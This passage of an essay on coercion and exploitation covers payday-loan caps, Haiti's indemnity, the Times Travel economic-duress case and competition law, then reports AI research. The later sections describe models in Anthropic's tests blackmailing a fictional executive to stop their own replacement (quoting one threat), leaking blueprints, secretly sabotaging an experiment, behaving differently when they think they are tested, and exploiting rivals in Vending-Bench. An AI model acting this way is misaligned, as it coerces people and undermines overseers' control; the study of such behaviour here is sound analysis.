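Since 2015 the United Kingdom has limited the cost of payday loans to 0.8% a day and the total of interest and fees to the amount borrowed. A £300 loan repaid after two weeks can cost at most £33.60, and however long the borrower takes to repay it, she never pays more than £300 in interest and fees. In 2017 the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimated that the cap was saving 760,000 borrowers £150 million a year. It found no evidence that people who were refused loans had turned to illegal lenders.

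Illinois set a much lower cap of 36% a year in 2021. A lender could then earn about $4 on a two-week loan of $300, which would not cover the invented costs above. Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, in *Credit for Me but Not for Thee*, estimated that the cap reduced the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit by 44%. This estimate doesn't show whether the people who went without loans were better or worse off, and the studies by Morse and Melzer suggest that some were better off and others worse off.

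A price cap, like a court's cut to a tug master's fee, helps the weaker party only if the other side has profit to give up. A limit on rollovers need not make the first loan unprofitable, but it may if lenders depend on repeat customers.

### Haiti's payment for independence

Haiti took on its debt to France under threat. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and the victors declared independence as Haiti in 1804. In 1825 King Charles X offered to recognise the country if it paid 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists and halved its customs duties on French trade. His envoy brought the terms with a squadron of warships, and Haiti's president, Jean-Pierre Boyer, accepted them.

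The first instalment was 30 million francs, which Haiti didn't have. It borrowed 30 million from French bankers, who kept 6 million in commissions and handed over 24 million. Even before interest, Haiti owed 25% more than it had received. In 1838 France reduced the rest of the indemnity to 60 million, which brought the total to 90 million. The New York Times calculated in *The Ransom* (2022) that Haiti paid about 112 million francs, worth some $560 million today, on the indemnity and the first loan over several decades.

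In return, Haiti got recognition, which made trade easier and reduced the danger of invasion. But that danger came from France, and the colonists' losses included people they had no right to own. Like China in 1842, Haiti was paying to be left alone. It would have had the same complaint if France had charged no interest, or asked for 15 million francs instead of 150 million.

The bankers are harder to judge. They lent to a country that France had threatened, much as the second factory owner on Zimmerman's island offers work to a man someone else has kidnapped. If the bankers had no part in France's demand, they exploited Haiti without coercing it, but if they helped to plan it, they were closer to accomplices. In Ukraine's dispute over its $3 billion of bonds, the alleged threats and the loan came from the same state, but Ukraine received the money.

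In 2003 Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, asked France for about $21.7 billion, and France refused. In April 2025, on the two-hundredth anniversary of France's demand for the indemnity, Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that the demand was unjust and announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians, but did not promise repayment. One argument against repayment, that the agreement was valid under the law of 1825, is a weak answer to a moral claim because that law also allowed slavery.

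The amount France would owe is harder to decide. Returning the payments at today's value would cost about $560 million. The New York Times estimated that the money would have added at least $21 billion to Haiti's economy over time if it had stayed in the country. The second figure better reflects the position Haiti would have been in without the demand, but it depends on assumptions about how Haiti would have spent the money over two centuries.

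### Where the need came from

Walker-Thomas didn't make Williams poor. If it wronged her when she first bought on credit, the wrong was in the contract's terms, and fair terms would have corrected it. Haiti, however, borrowed to meet a need that France had created, so no interest rate could have made the debt fair.

Payday lending doesn't fit neatly with either case. The borrower is already short of money when she takes the loan, but if she can repay only by borrowing again, the loan helps cause the next shortage. The store's clause had a similar effect, because it gave Williams more to lose with each purchase. Both the loan and the clause make the borrower's need worse by degrees, and how much worse depends on the fee, the repayment schedule and what the lender can take.

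The payday lender's power to make things worse for the borrower comes from a contract she agreed to, so her loan differs from an extorted debt in more than how much of the debtor's need the creditor caused. If the contract was valid, the lender is only collecting what she owes, as long as it uses lawful means. If it was invalid because she had no reasonable choice and the terms were grossly unfair, the lender's later demands may violate her rights. An unfair loan can therefore lead to coercion without being coercive itself. The employer in debt bondage goes further, because he uses the debt to justify controlling where the worker can go.

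## Monopoly-imposed contracts: the airline and the travel agent

A lender who enforces a valid loan relies on a right the borrower gave. A monopolist may not need such a right, because it can get harsh terms by refusing to deal on any others. In 2012 Pakistan International Airlines did this to a travel agency to which it owed a large amount of commission.

Times Travel was a small agency in Birmingham, run by a father and son, that sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets to Pakistan. No other airline flew there directly from Britain, and the airline could end the agency's contract at a month's notice. *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (Hodge and Burrows, 2021) describes what the airline did after British agents began to claim unpaid commission. On 14 September 2012 it told all of them that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered new ones.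 Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. On 24 September the agency signed a new contract that restored its tickets but released the airline from every claim for past commission. The airline had shown the father a draft earlier that month, but wouldn't let him take a copy away to discuss with his son or a lawyer.

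The agency later asked the courts to cancel the new contract so that it could sue for the commission. It had three main claims:

| Commission claimed | Amount before interest | Did the airline owe it? | Did the airline believe it owed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% basic commission after October 2010 | £1.215 million | Yes | No, it genuinely thought this commission had ended |
| Extra commission after June 2008 | About £250,000 to £300,000 | No | No |
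| Commission on fuel surcharges | £56,639 | Yes | The agency didn't prove that it did |

The agency would have had to give credit for about £435,000 that it had already received on ticket sales. It therefore seems to have signed away more than £800,000, though the judges thought the figures unclear. If it had refused to sign, it would have kept its claims but lost its business, and it might not have survived long enough to collect, since the trial judge did not rule until 2017.

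The trial judge allowed the agency to cancel the contract, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. In August 2021 all five Supreme Court judges ruled for the airline. Lord Hodge wrote for four of them, and Lord Burrows reached the same result for a different reason.

### What makes a lawful threat illegitimate?

A party that wants to cancel a contract for economic duress has to prove three things:

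1. The other party made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure.
2. The threat or pressure caused it to agree.
3. It had no reasonable alternative.

The airline didn't dispute the second and third. The agency accepted that the airline had threatened nothing unlawful. The airline breached its contract by failing to pay the commission, but the agency signed because it feared losing its tickets, which the airline was free to stop supplying.

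Some legal scholars think that only unlawful threats should count as duress. Peter Birks disagreed, but he recognized that if lawful threats can count, judges have to decide which kinds of pressure are socially acceptable. The Supreme Court kept the doctrine of lawful-act duress anyway, partly because blackmailers often threaten to do something lawful, and it would be odd if the criminal law could punish such a threat but the civil law of duress ignored it.

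Hodge found two types of case in which English courts had already given relief. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime to get a benefit from the criminal or a close relative. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank's representatives pointed out that a conviction would mean transportation for life, and the father agreed to take on the debt. In a 1937 case, a finance company got a guarantee from a family firm by implying that it would otherwise prosecute one of two brothers for forgery. The other brother signed because he feared a prosecution would kill their seriously ill father.

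In the other type, someone who faces a legal claim uses disreputable means to weaken the claimant's position, then makes the claimant give up the claim. James Ting, the former chairman of a collapsed company, used forgery and false evidence to block a plan that would have paid for the company's liquidation. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators promised not to pursue him if he dropped his opposition. The Privy Council, a court of final appeal for some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, held in 2010 that the promise did not bind them.

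A shipping case from 2012 was closer to ordinary commerce. The owners of the *Cenk K* had agreed to carry a customer's scrap metal to China but hired the ship out to someone else. They promised the customer a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customer didn't look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners refused to provide the substitute unless the customer gave up its claims. A judge upheld the arbitrators' finding of duress.

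The shipowners and Ting resemble Anderson's rescuer who digs the hole and pushes someone in. Each helped create the weakness that made the other side give in.

### Why the court allowed the airline to use its monopoly

Hodge thought the airline had not done the same when it cut the ticket allocation. He called the cut "a hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power" and held that it could not by itself be illegitimate pressure. The airline had used no forgery or false assurances, and the old contract entitled it to reduce the number of tickets.

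His reasoning depends on two doctrines that English law lacks. It has no general duty to bargain in good faith, and it doesn't release people from contracts merely because the other side had more bargaining power. Lord Denning's principle in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* would have gone some way towards the second, but later judges rejected it. Hodge mentions the tug master who demanded £1,000 for a tow, but suggests that the court's power to cut his fee may depend on special rules of maritime law. A monopoly supplier on land may refuse to deal, or demand a premium for dealing, and Hodge thought it was for Parliament to decide whether to stop it. (The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale would have said that the law already takes the owner's side when it enforces the right to refuse.)

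A case from New Zealand shows how far this freedom extends. Three men received an offer of 112 million Australian dollars for the tourism company they owned. One of them held only 6.2% of the shares, worth about $6.9 million at that price, but the sale needed his approval. He refused to sell unless each of the others paid him an extra $2 million. They paid, and one of them later tried to recover his money, claiming duress. The court called the small shareholder's behaviour opportunistic but let him keep the money.

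The airline's conduct is harder to defend than his. He asked for a larger share of a new gain, whereas the airline wanted to avoid paying an existing debt. The trial judge also found that it had ended the contracts to make agents give up their claims, some of which were clearly valid. Apart from creating that pressure, the airline apparently had little reason to turn away a willing seller of its tickets, which looks like one of the features that separate blackmail from a hard bargain. The other feature is missing, because Times Travel had built its business on those tickets and was probably no worse off than if the airline had never existed.

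The *Cenk K* makes Hodge's position harder to defend, because the shipowners and the airline had both broken contracts and then demanded that the victim give up its claims. The best distinction between the cases is that the shipowners' breach left the customer without a ship, and their false assurances kept it from finding another. Times Travel depended on the airline from the start, and would have done so even if the airline had paid every commission on time.

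### Burrows's bad-faith test and the stolen cigarettes

Burrows focused on whether the demand was justified. In his view, a demand that someone give up a claim is illegitimate if two conditions hold:

- **Increased vulnerability.** The party making the demand has deliberately created or increased the other party's vulnerability to it.
- **Bad faith.** That party has no defence to the claim and doesn't genuinely believe that it has one.

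The airline met the first condition when it cut the agency's tickets from 300 to 60. It didn't meet the second, because it honestly but wrongly believed that it no longer owed the 9% commission. The fuel-surcharge claim was so strong that the agency could probably have won it without a full trial, but the agency had to prove bad faith and had not done so. Burrows said the agency would have won the case if it had proved bad faith.

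He took the bad-faith condition from *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1990s. Gallaher, the only distributor of several popular cigarette brands in England, delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse. Thieves stole the cigarettes before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher mistakenly believed that CTN bore the risk, and demanded the price of £17,000. CTN paid after Gallaher threatened to stop giving it credit, then sued to get the money back.

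CTN lost. Lord Justice Steyn gave three reasons: the two companies were trading at arm's length, Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason, and it genuinely thought CTN owed the money. He called the last reason "critically important". One of the other judges was uneasy that Gallaher was keeping the £17,000 even though it now knew CTN had never owed it.

Hodge and Burrows agree about what the courts should have decided in both cases. They disagree about what should happen if the facts change:

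| Situation | Hodge | Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| The airline believes it owes nothing (the actual case) | No duress | No duress |
| The airline knows it owes the commission | No duress | Duress |
| Gallaher believes CTN owes the £17,000 (the actual case) | No duress | No duress |
| Gallaher knows CTN doesn't owe it | No duress | Duress |
| The airline demands a large fee for a new contract | No duress | No duress |

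Burrows's verdict on the fourth case goes beyond his own two conditions, because Gallaher did nothing to make CTN more vulnerable. He thought it was enough that Gallaher would have been exploiting a monopoly to support a claim it knew to be false.

Hodge's main objection concerns the last row. Suppose the airline had paid the agency £1.2 million in overdue commission and then charged £1.2 million for the new contract. The agency would have been in the same financial position as if it had given up its claim, but both judges would have enforced the contract. Hodge questioned why the airline's choice of method should matter. Burrows replied that only making the agency give up its claim involves bad faith about an existing right, which gives courts a clear standard for telling dishonesty from ordinary bargaining.

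That is a good reason for courts to draw the line there, but the agency would find the fee just as hard to refuse. Burrows's test protects what the weaker party already has a right to. It doesn't help a customer whose only complaint is that a monopolist charges too much. The test therefore fits Wertheimer's account of coercion, in which the proposal must threaten something the recipient is owed.

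Hodge also worried about proof. Most commercial disputes settle, often before either side knows who is right, and a company can usually find a lawyer who thinks its position is arguable. Burrows answered that judges needn't accept whatever a company says it believed. The more unreasonable the belief, the more evidence they will want that the company held it.

The agency could also have argued that the new contract was unconscionable. Nearly all the successful claimants in such English cases have been individuals who were, for example, old, ill or inexperienced, but Burrows noted that a company's very weak bargaining position might qualify. Because the agency didn't make this argument, the court didn't decide whether the airline's refusal to let the director take the draft away would have supported it.

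### Later cases and rival tests

The most important later ruling is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Russia's $3 billion loan to Ukraine. The judges relied on the airline case and, as Linklaters' *Ukraine's defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial* notes, repeated that lawful economic threats rarely amount to duress. They sent Russia's alleged threats of force to trial. After this ruling, Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, counts lawful threats to the person as a third type of lawful-act duress. None of the three types covers a supplier that simply uses its market power.

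In a 2022 High Court case, Griffiths considered a deed in which a man had promised to pay a Saudi company the equivalent of about £4 million. The man said he had signed under duress. JD Supra reports that the judge found only one alleged threat proved, that of criminal proceedings, and applied the requirements from the airline case. Such a threat resembles the one in *Williams v Bayley* and doesn't depend on the threatener having market power.

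Australia's highest court has not decided whether lawful-act duress exists there. A New South Wales court rejected it in 2005, but judges in other states have been more receptive. Most Australian judges who accept it ask whether the threat is out of proportion to the threatener's legitimate interest in what it demands. It isn't obvious how to apply that test to the airline. Cutting off most of an agency's tickets is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about commission, but an airline that thinks it owes nothing has a legitimate interest in ending the dispute.

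Garske prefers Hodge's standard, under which the threatener's conduct must be so reprehensible that it would be unconscionable to enforce the contract. He argues that the other tests give too little weight to what the threatener did beforehand, such as Ting's forgery. Burrows objected that nobody can predict what judges will find reprehensible. Garske accepts that "unconscionable" gets its meaning from decided cases, but points out that courts use it in many other areas of private law. He compares the standard to a cricket umpire's power to penalise anything the umpire considers unfair, which doesn't undermine the rest of the rules.

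Shmilovits's *Shades of Legality* calls the Supreme Court's definition of illegitimate pressure question-begging, much as critics call moral baselines circular. Shmilovits would ask whether the threat corresponds to the type of transaction. A threat to prosecute someone's son is unrelated to a loan guarantee, but refusing to supply tickets is an ordinary part of bargaining over a ticket agency. Waiving an old debt is less clearly part of that bargain.

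### What competition law can do about a monopolist's terms

By leaving monopolies to Parliament, Hodge left them mainly to competition law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. Many abuses are *exclusionary*, meaning they keep rivals out of the market. But the article also covers *exploitative* abuses, and gives the example of imposing unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions. Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a nearly identical prohibition.

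An authority first has to show that the company is dominant, which means roughly that it can act without much regard for its competitors and customers. To do that, it has to define the market. If enough passengers to Pakistan were willing to change planes in the Gulf, the only airline with direct flights might not be dominant.

The usual test for an unfair price comes from *United Brands* (1978), a European Court of Justice case about bananas. A competition authority first compares the price with the cost of production to see whether the margin is excessive. If it is, the authority then asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or in comparison with competing products. The European Commission lost on this point in *United Brands* because it hadn't properly examined the company's costs, and a price about 7% above those of its main competitors wasn't enough to prove an abuse.

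The Italian competition authority had a stronger case against the drug company Aspen, which sold several old cancer medicines that had no adequate substitutes. Aspen raised their prices by 300% to 1,500% and threatened to interrupt supplies while negotiating with Italy's medicines agency. In 2016 the authority fined Aspen about €5.2 million for abusing its dominant position. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2020.

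The European Commission investigated Aspen's prices in the rest of the European Economic Area because it was concerned that they exceeded costs by almost 300% on average, even after allowing for a reasonable profit. If cost and reasonable profit came to €10, for example, the price would have been nearly €40. In 2021 Aspen promised to cut its prices by about 73% on average, which would bring €40 down to about €11. The Commission made that promise binding without ruling on whether Aspen had broken the law.

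A buyer who relied on duress would have had to show that Aspen's threats were illegitimate, and under Hodge's approach a monopolist's refusal to supply is normally legitimate. Competition law doesn't require a threat, so an authority can act on the price itself, punish the company and protect customers who have never complained. The standard resembles Wertheimer's hypothetical competitive market, and it is a matter of degree because it depends on how far the price exceeds costs. But applying it takes a great deal of evidence, and regulators rarely bring such cases, partly because high prices can attract new competitors and reward useful investment.

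Unfair terms are subject to a similar prohibition. In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), which concerned an organisation that collected royalties for musicians, the European Court of Justice held that a dominant organisation can commit an abuse by imposing obligations that its purpose doesn't require and that unfairly restrict its members' freedom. On this approach, the waiver in Times Travel's new contract looks more vulnerable to challenge than a low rate of commission would, because an airline has to agree some rate with its agents but doesn't need to be released from its old debts to sell tickets through them.

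### Contracts that nobody can negotiate

Times Travel's original contract included a standard form from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. An airline with many rivals on its route could presumably have used the same form. Companies in competitive markets also offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, because negotiating each contract separately would cost more than most contracts are worth.

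Suppose a fairer cancellation term would cost a gym £2 per member and be worth £5 to each member. If people compare terms before joining, a gym that offers the fairer term can charge £3 more and still attract customers from its rivals, even though no customer negotiates. If people look only at the price, a gym can drop the term and undercut its rivals by £2, so competition makes the terms worse. A monopolist with well-informed customers would have a reason to include the term, since it could then raise the price by up to £5.

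A harsh standard term may be a sign that customers don't understand it, as Ora Lee Williams apparently didn't understand the furniture store's clause. A monopolist, meanwhile, may offer good terms at a very high price. To find out whether a company has monopoly power, we need to know what its customers could get elsewhere. Even if the airline had negotiated every line of the new contract with Times Travel, the agency would still have had nobody else to buy direct flights from.

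## AI models that blackmail in tests

An airline with the only direct flights can get its way by refusing to sell tickets. An AI model that handles a company's email has nothing to sell, but it may find a secret it could use as leverage. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what AI models would do with such a secret.

Anthropic first reported the results in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's testing. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where it had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The rate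 was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a larger study that followed in June, tested 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", a system that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and was hiding an affair. The researchers did not tell Claude Opus 4 to blackmail anyone, but in a message that Anthropic published, it warned Johnson that his wife and the board would receive evidence of the affair if he went ahead. It continued, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

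The researchers ran two main versions, 100 times per model. In one, they told Alex to serve American interests, while the company was adopting a more global outlook, which the new system shared. In the other, Alex had no assigned goal, and the new system performed better but had the same priorities.

| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
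| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
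| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The system card's 84% is more comparable to the 86% in this table than to the 96%, because the new system shared the old one's aims in both the 84% and 86% tests. The instructions differed, though, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Removing the goal conflict affected some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether, while Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. Anthropic doesn't conclude that Claude Opus 4 wanted to survive. In some runs the models cited self-preservation in their written reasoning, but in others they assumed that the shutdown would harm the company or questioned whether the new system had the same priorities.

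When the researchers removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle. To test a goal conflict without a threat of replacement, they used a different scenario, in which Alex could leak military blueprints to a rival company. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. A model can therefore act harmfully without a threat to its operation, but this result doesn't show that a goal conflict alone leads to blackmail.

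### Objections to the tests

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. Anthropic suggests that artificial tests may therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in real use.

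The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded. In runs already heading towards blackmail, the model might have been more likely to describe the situation as real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions. Raising the question itself seems to have reduced blackmail, since the overall rate would have been about 30% even if every run in which the model took no view had ended in blackmail.

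Critics can also object that the researchers left the models few options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. In the system card's scenario, Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Anthropic says the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study of 10 models in which adding an external channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%.

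The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in an ordinary office. But the models always had one acceptable alternative: letting the company replace them. One version of the instructions also clearly ruled out blackmail by telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. It still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

Another objection is that the scenario reads like fiction, with a deadline placed next to a guilty secret. Anthropic concedes that this may have prompted the models to use the secret simply because it was there. The researchers had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. They reply that most of the other developers' models behaved the same way, and that no model used the secret in the control runs, where it was still present. The control runs show that the secret alone isn't enough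 to prompt blackmail, but they don't rule out that the models recognised a familiar plot once the emails also supplied a motive.

Finally, Kyle doesn't exist, so nobody was coerced. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no case like this in real use, but a similar one has since occurred. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which, according to the paper, was meant to coerce him into changing his mind. Whether that counts as coercion depends on whether giving in would have helped him. The attack had already harmed him, so it could work as a threat only if the agent might withdraw it or publish more.

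### Retraining and the newer models

*Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, traces the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, such as an email account. The researchers think that in the blackmail scenario the model fell back on its original training text, treating the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters do in such stories, many of them science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

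The team first retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a similar chance to do harm. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

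The stories' success fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since good examples might improve behaviour whatever caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 deserve some caution, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios. Anthropic did not train the later models on such scenarios, so their scores are more informative, but it says its checks can't rule out other harmful behaviour.

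*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside replication, also found no blackmail in 24 runs of the scenario, six each with GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least half the responses hit a length limit before the model gave a final answer, though its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. Six runs per model is also a very small sample. A model that blackmailed people a tenth of the time would still show no blackmail in six runs slightly more than half the time. The researchers suspect that developers' training now covers the scenario because it has been public for so long. If so, a good score may be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar temptation.

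Lynch and colleagues looked for such temptations in newer models from six developers. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it had objected to, while ten of the other eleven models never did so. They warn against ranking models by these results, because they were searching for failures and had adapted the scenario to particular models. The results suggest that a model can pass the blackmail test and still act against the people it works for. They don't contradict Anthropic's claim of progress, because none of the four kinds of failure described in the study is blackmail.

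### Is the message a threat?

Suppose Kyle were real. If he refused, his wife and the board would learn about the affair. In the normal course of events, he would have wiped Alex and kept his secret, so the message is a threat by that baseline. It is also a threat by Frankfurt's baseline, because without Alex nobody would have proposed to expose him.

Under a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether Alex may reveal the affair. The case against Alex revealing it is stronger than the case against Beth, who happened to see Henry with someone else. Alex has this information only because the company trusted it with company email, and sending private messages to an employee's wife would abuse that trust. On this view, the threatened act is wrong, so the "inheritance" account applies easily and the paradox of blackmail doesn't arise. Someone who thinks Kyle's wife has a right to know could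 disagree, but even they would probably not want an email system to decide the matter.

Armstrong and Nesov's test gives a less stable answer, because it depends on what Alex would do if it expected Kyle to ignore its demand. If the model would then keep quiet, its demand is extortion. But in one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no demand and emailed Kyle's wife so that the crisis would distract him from the wipe. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company about the affair to damage his credibility. A model with such a plan has a reason to expose Kyle whether or not he responds, so by this test an offer to keep quiet in return for its survival would count as trade. This counts against the test, because Kyle has no less reason to complain when exposing him would be useful to Alex.

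### A demand for survival instead of money

Alex doesn't ask for money, but this makes little difference to whether it coerces Kyle, because neither Feinberg's account of coercion nor Wertheimer's depends on what the threatener wants to gain.

The motive could affect whether the threat is *justified*. If Kyle were about to murder someone, the intended victim could surely threaten to reveal his affair to stop him. Alex's threat would be defensible in the same way only if an AI model had a similarly strong right to go on existing, in which case the company would be wrong to wipe it. If the company is entitled to replace its own software, Alex has no such defence. Alex's assigned goal doesn't justify the threat either, because the company that told it to serve American interests can change its mind, just as it can tell a salesperson to stop selling in Europe.

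The motive matters more if the charge is exploitation. Vrousalis holds that an exploiter uses power over someone to enrich himself. It isn't clear that Alex can benefit from anything, and if it acts only for an assigned goal, any benefit is meant for someone else. So we can be much more confident that Alex threatens Kyle than that it exploits him.

Alex also demands something that belongs to the company, not to Kyle. Kyle is like a negotiator who is blackmailed into signing a treaty to keep a private indiscretion secret. Under the Vienna Convention, such a treaty doesn't bind the negotiator's state. By the same reasoning, if Kyle cancels the wipe to protect his marriage, the company shouldn't have to treat the cancellation as its own decision.

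### Coercion without clear intentions

Anthropic says the models chose harm "intentionally". It cites reasoning in which they compared their options and recognised that blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, called it "risky and unethical" before recommending it. But if the 2026 explanation is right, a model may have been continuing a story, and the intention may belong to the character in it.

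A system can aim at something in a weaker sense that doesn't require wanting it. A chess program aims at checkmate in that it adjusts its moves to make checkmate more likely. The control runs are good evidence that some models aimed at stopping the wipe in this sense, since the blackmail disappeared when the reason for it was removed. The runs don't show that the models wanted anything or understood what a threat does to a person.

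Theories of coercion differ over how much more is necessary:

| Theory | What it requires of the threatener | Can Alex coerce Kyle without full intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Nothing beyond a proposal that puts pressure on the recipient | Yes |
| Nozick | An aim of preventing a choice | Yes, if the weaker kind of aim is enough |
| Wertheimer | A wrongful proposal | Only if something without duties can make one |
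| White | Responsibility for the threatened harm, which the threat shifts to the recipient | Doubtful |
| Berman | Willingness to harm someone without believing it justified | Unclear |

Berman's theory is hard to apply to AI models because it was designed for people. If the line from Grok 3 Beta expresses a belief, it looks like the evidence of bad faith that Berman wants. But if the system has no beliefs, its not believing that exposing Kyle is justified doesn't show bad faith. White's account has a similar problem. If Alex can't be responsible for exposing Kyle, it has no responsibility to pass on to him.

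On those last two theories, Kyle might be like Frankfurt's traveller, who faces an avalanche that is nobody's fault. He has the same reason to give in as if a human had sent the email, but Alex hasn't wronged him. The developer or the company that gave Alex access to email may have wronged him through carelessness, which is a different wrong from coercion.

Still, Alex differs from the snow, which falls on the traveller because of where he walks. Alex's email offers Kyle safety in return for a particular decision. This gives the company a practical reason to treat the message as coercive, whatever Alex is. It can ignore a cancellation that Kyle made under pressure, just as it could if an employee had blackmailed him. A policy of ignoring such demands might also deter a system that aims to survive, because threats would no longer help it do so, but a system that is only continuing a story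 might make the threat anyway.

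## AI agents that exploit weaker parties in simulated markets

In the blackmail tests, an AI model had a secret it could use against one person. A model that runs a business deals with many people who need something from it, and it can take advantage of most of them without making a threat. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, created a simulation called Vending-Bench to test whether models could run a business coherently over a long period. The simulation has also shown how models treat customers, suppliers and rivals when only profit counts.

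In the current version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, manages its stock and sets prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that some suppliers are hostile, some deliveries fail and some customers demand refunds. The score is the model's bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs, so a dollar saved by lying counts as much as a dollar earned honestly. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the instructions tell the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance.

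In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because they all had human pseudonyms. A set of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes instructions saying that only the most profitable agents will keep operating and the others will be shut down. The models are therefore under pressure themselves, as they were in the blackmail tests.

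News reports often confuse the solo and competitive versions of the vending test. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone. In the Arena round, where it competed against other models, TechFeed reports that it made about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both give the $11,182 as the result of the competition. That suggests Opus 5 beat its rivals by cheating them, although it came second.

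### Selling to a rival with empty shelves

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in the single-agent test in February 2026, with an average of $8,018. In the Arena, when a rival called Owen, run by GPT-5.2, ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 wrote, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It then sold Owen goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Inc. reports that Andon Labs listed "taking advantage of a player" in a desperate situation among the model's concerning actions.

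The markups may be less harsh than they sound. Suppose a chocolate bar cost Opus 4.6 $1 and Owen could resell it for $2.50, the price that Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to charge for standard items. At the highest markup, Owen would pay $1.75, and each would gain 75 cents. If exploitation depends on how a deal divides the gains, this equal split is hardly exploitation. Wertheimer would ask what other wholesalers would have charged, and might find the markup excessive. On Wood's theory, the sale was exploitative at any price because Opus 4.6 used Owen's shortage.

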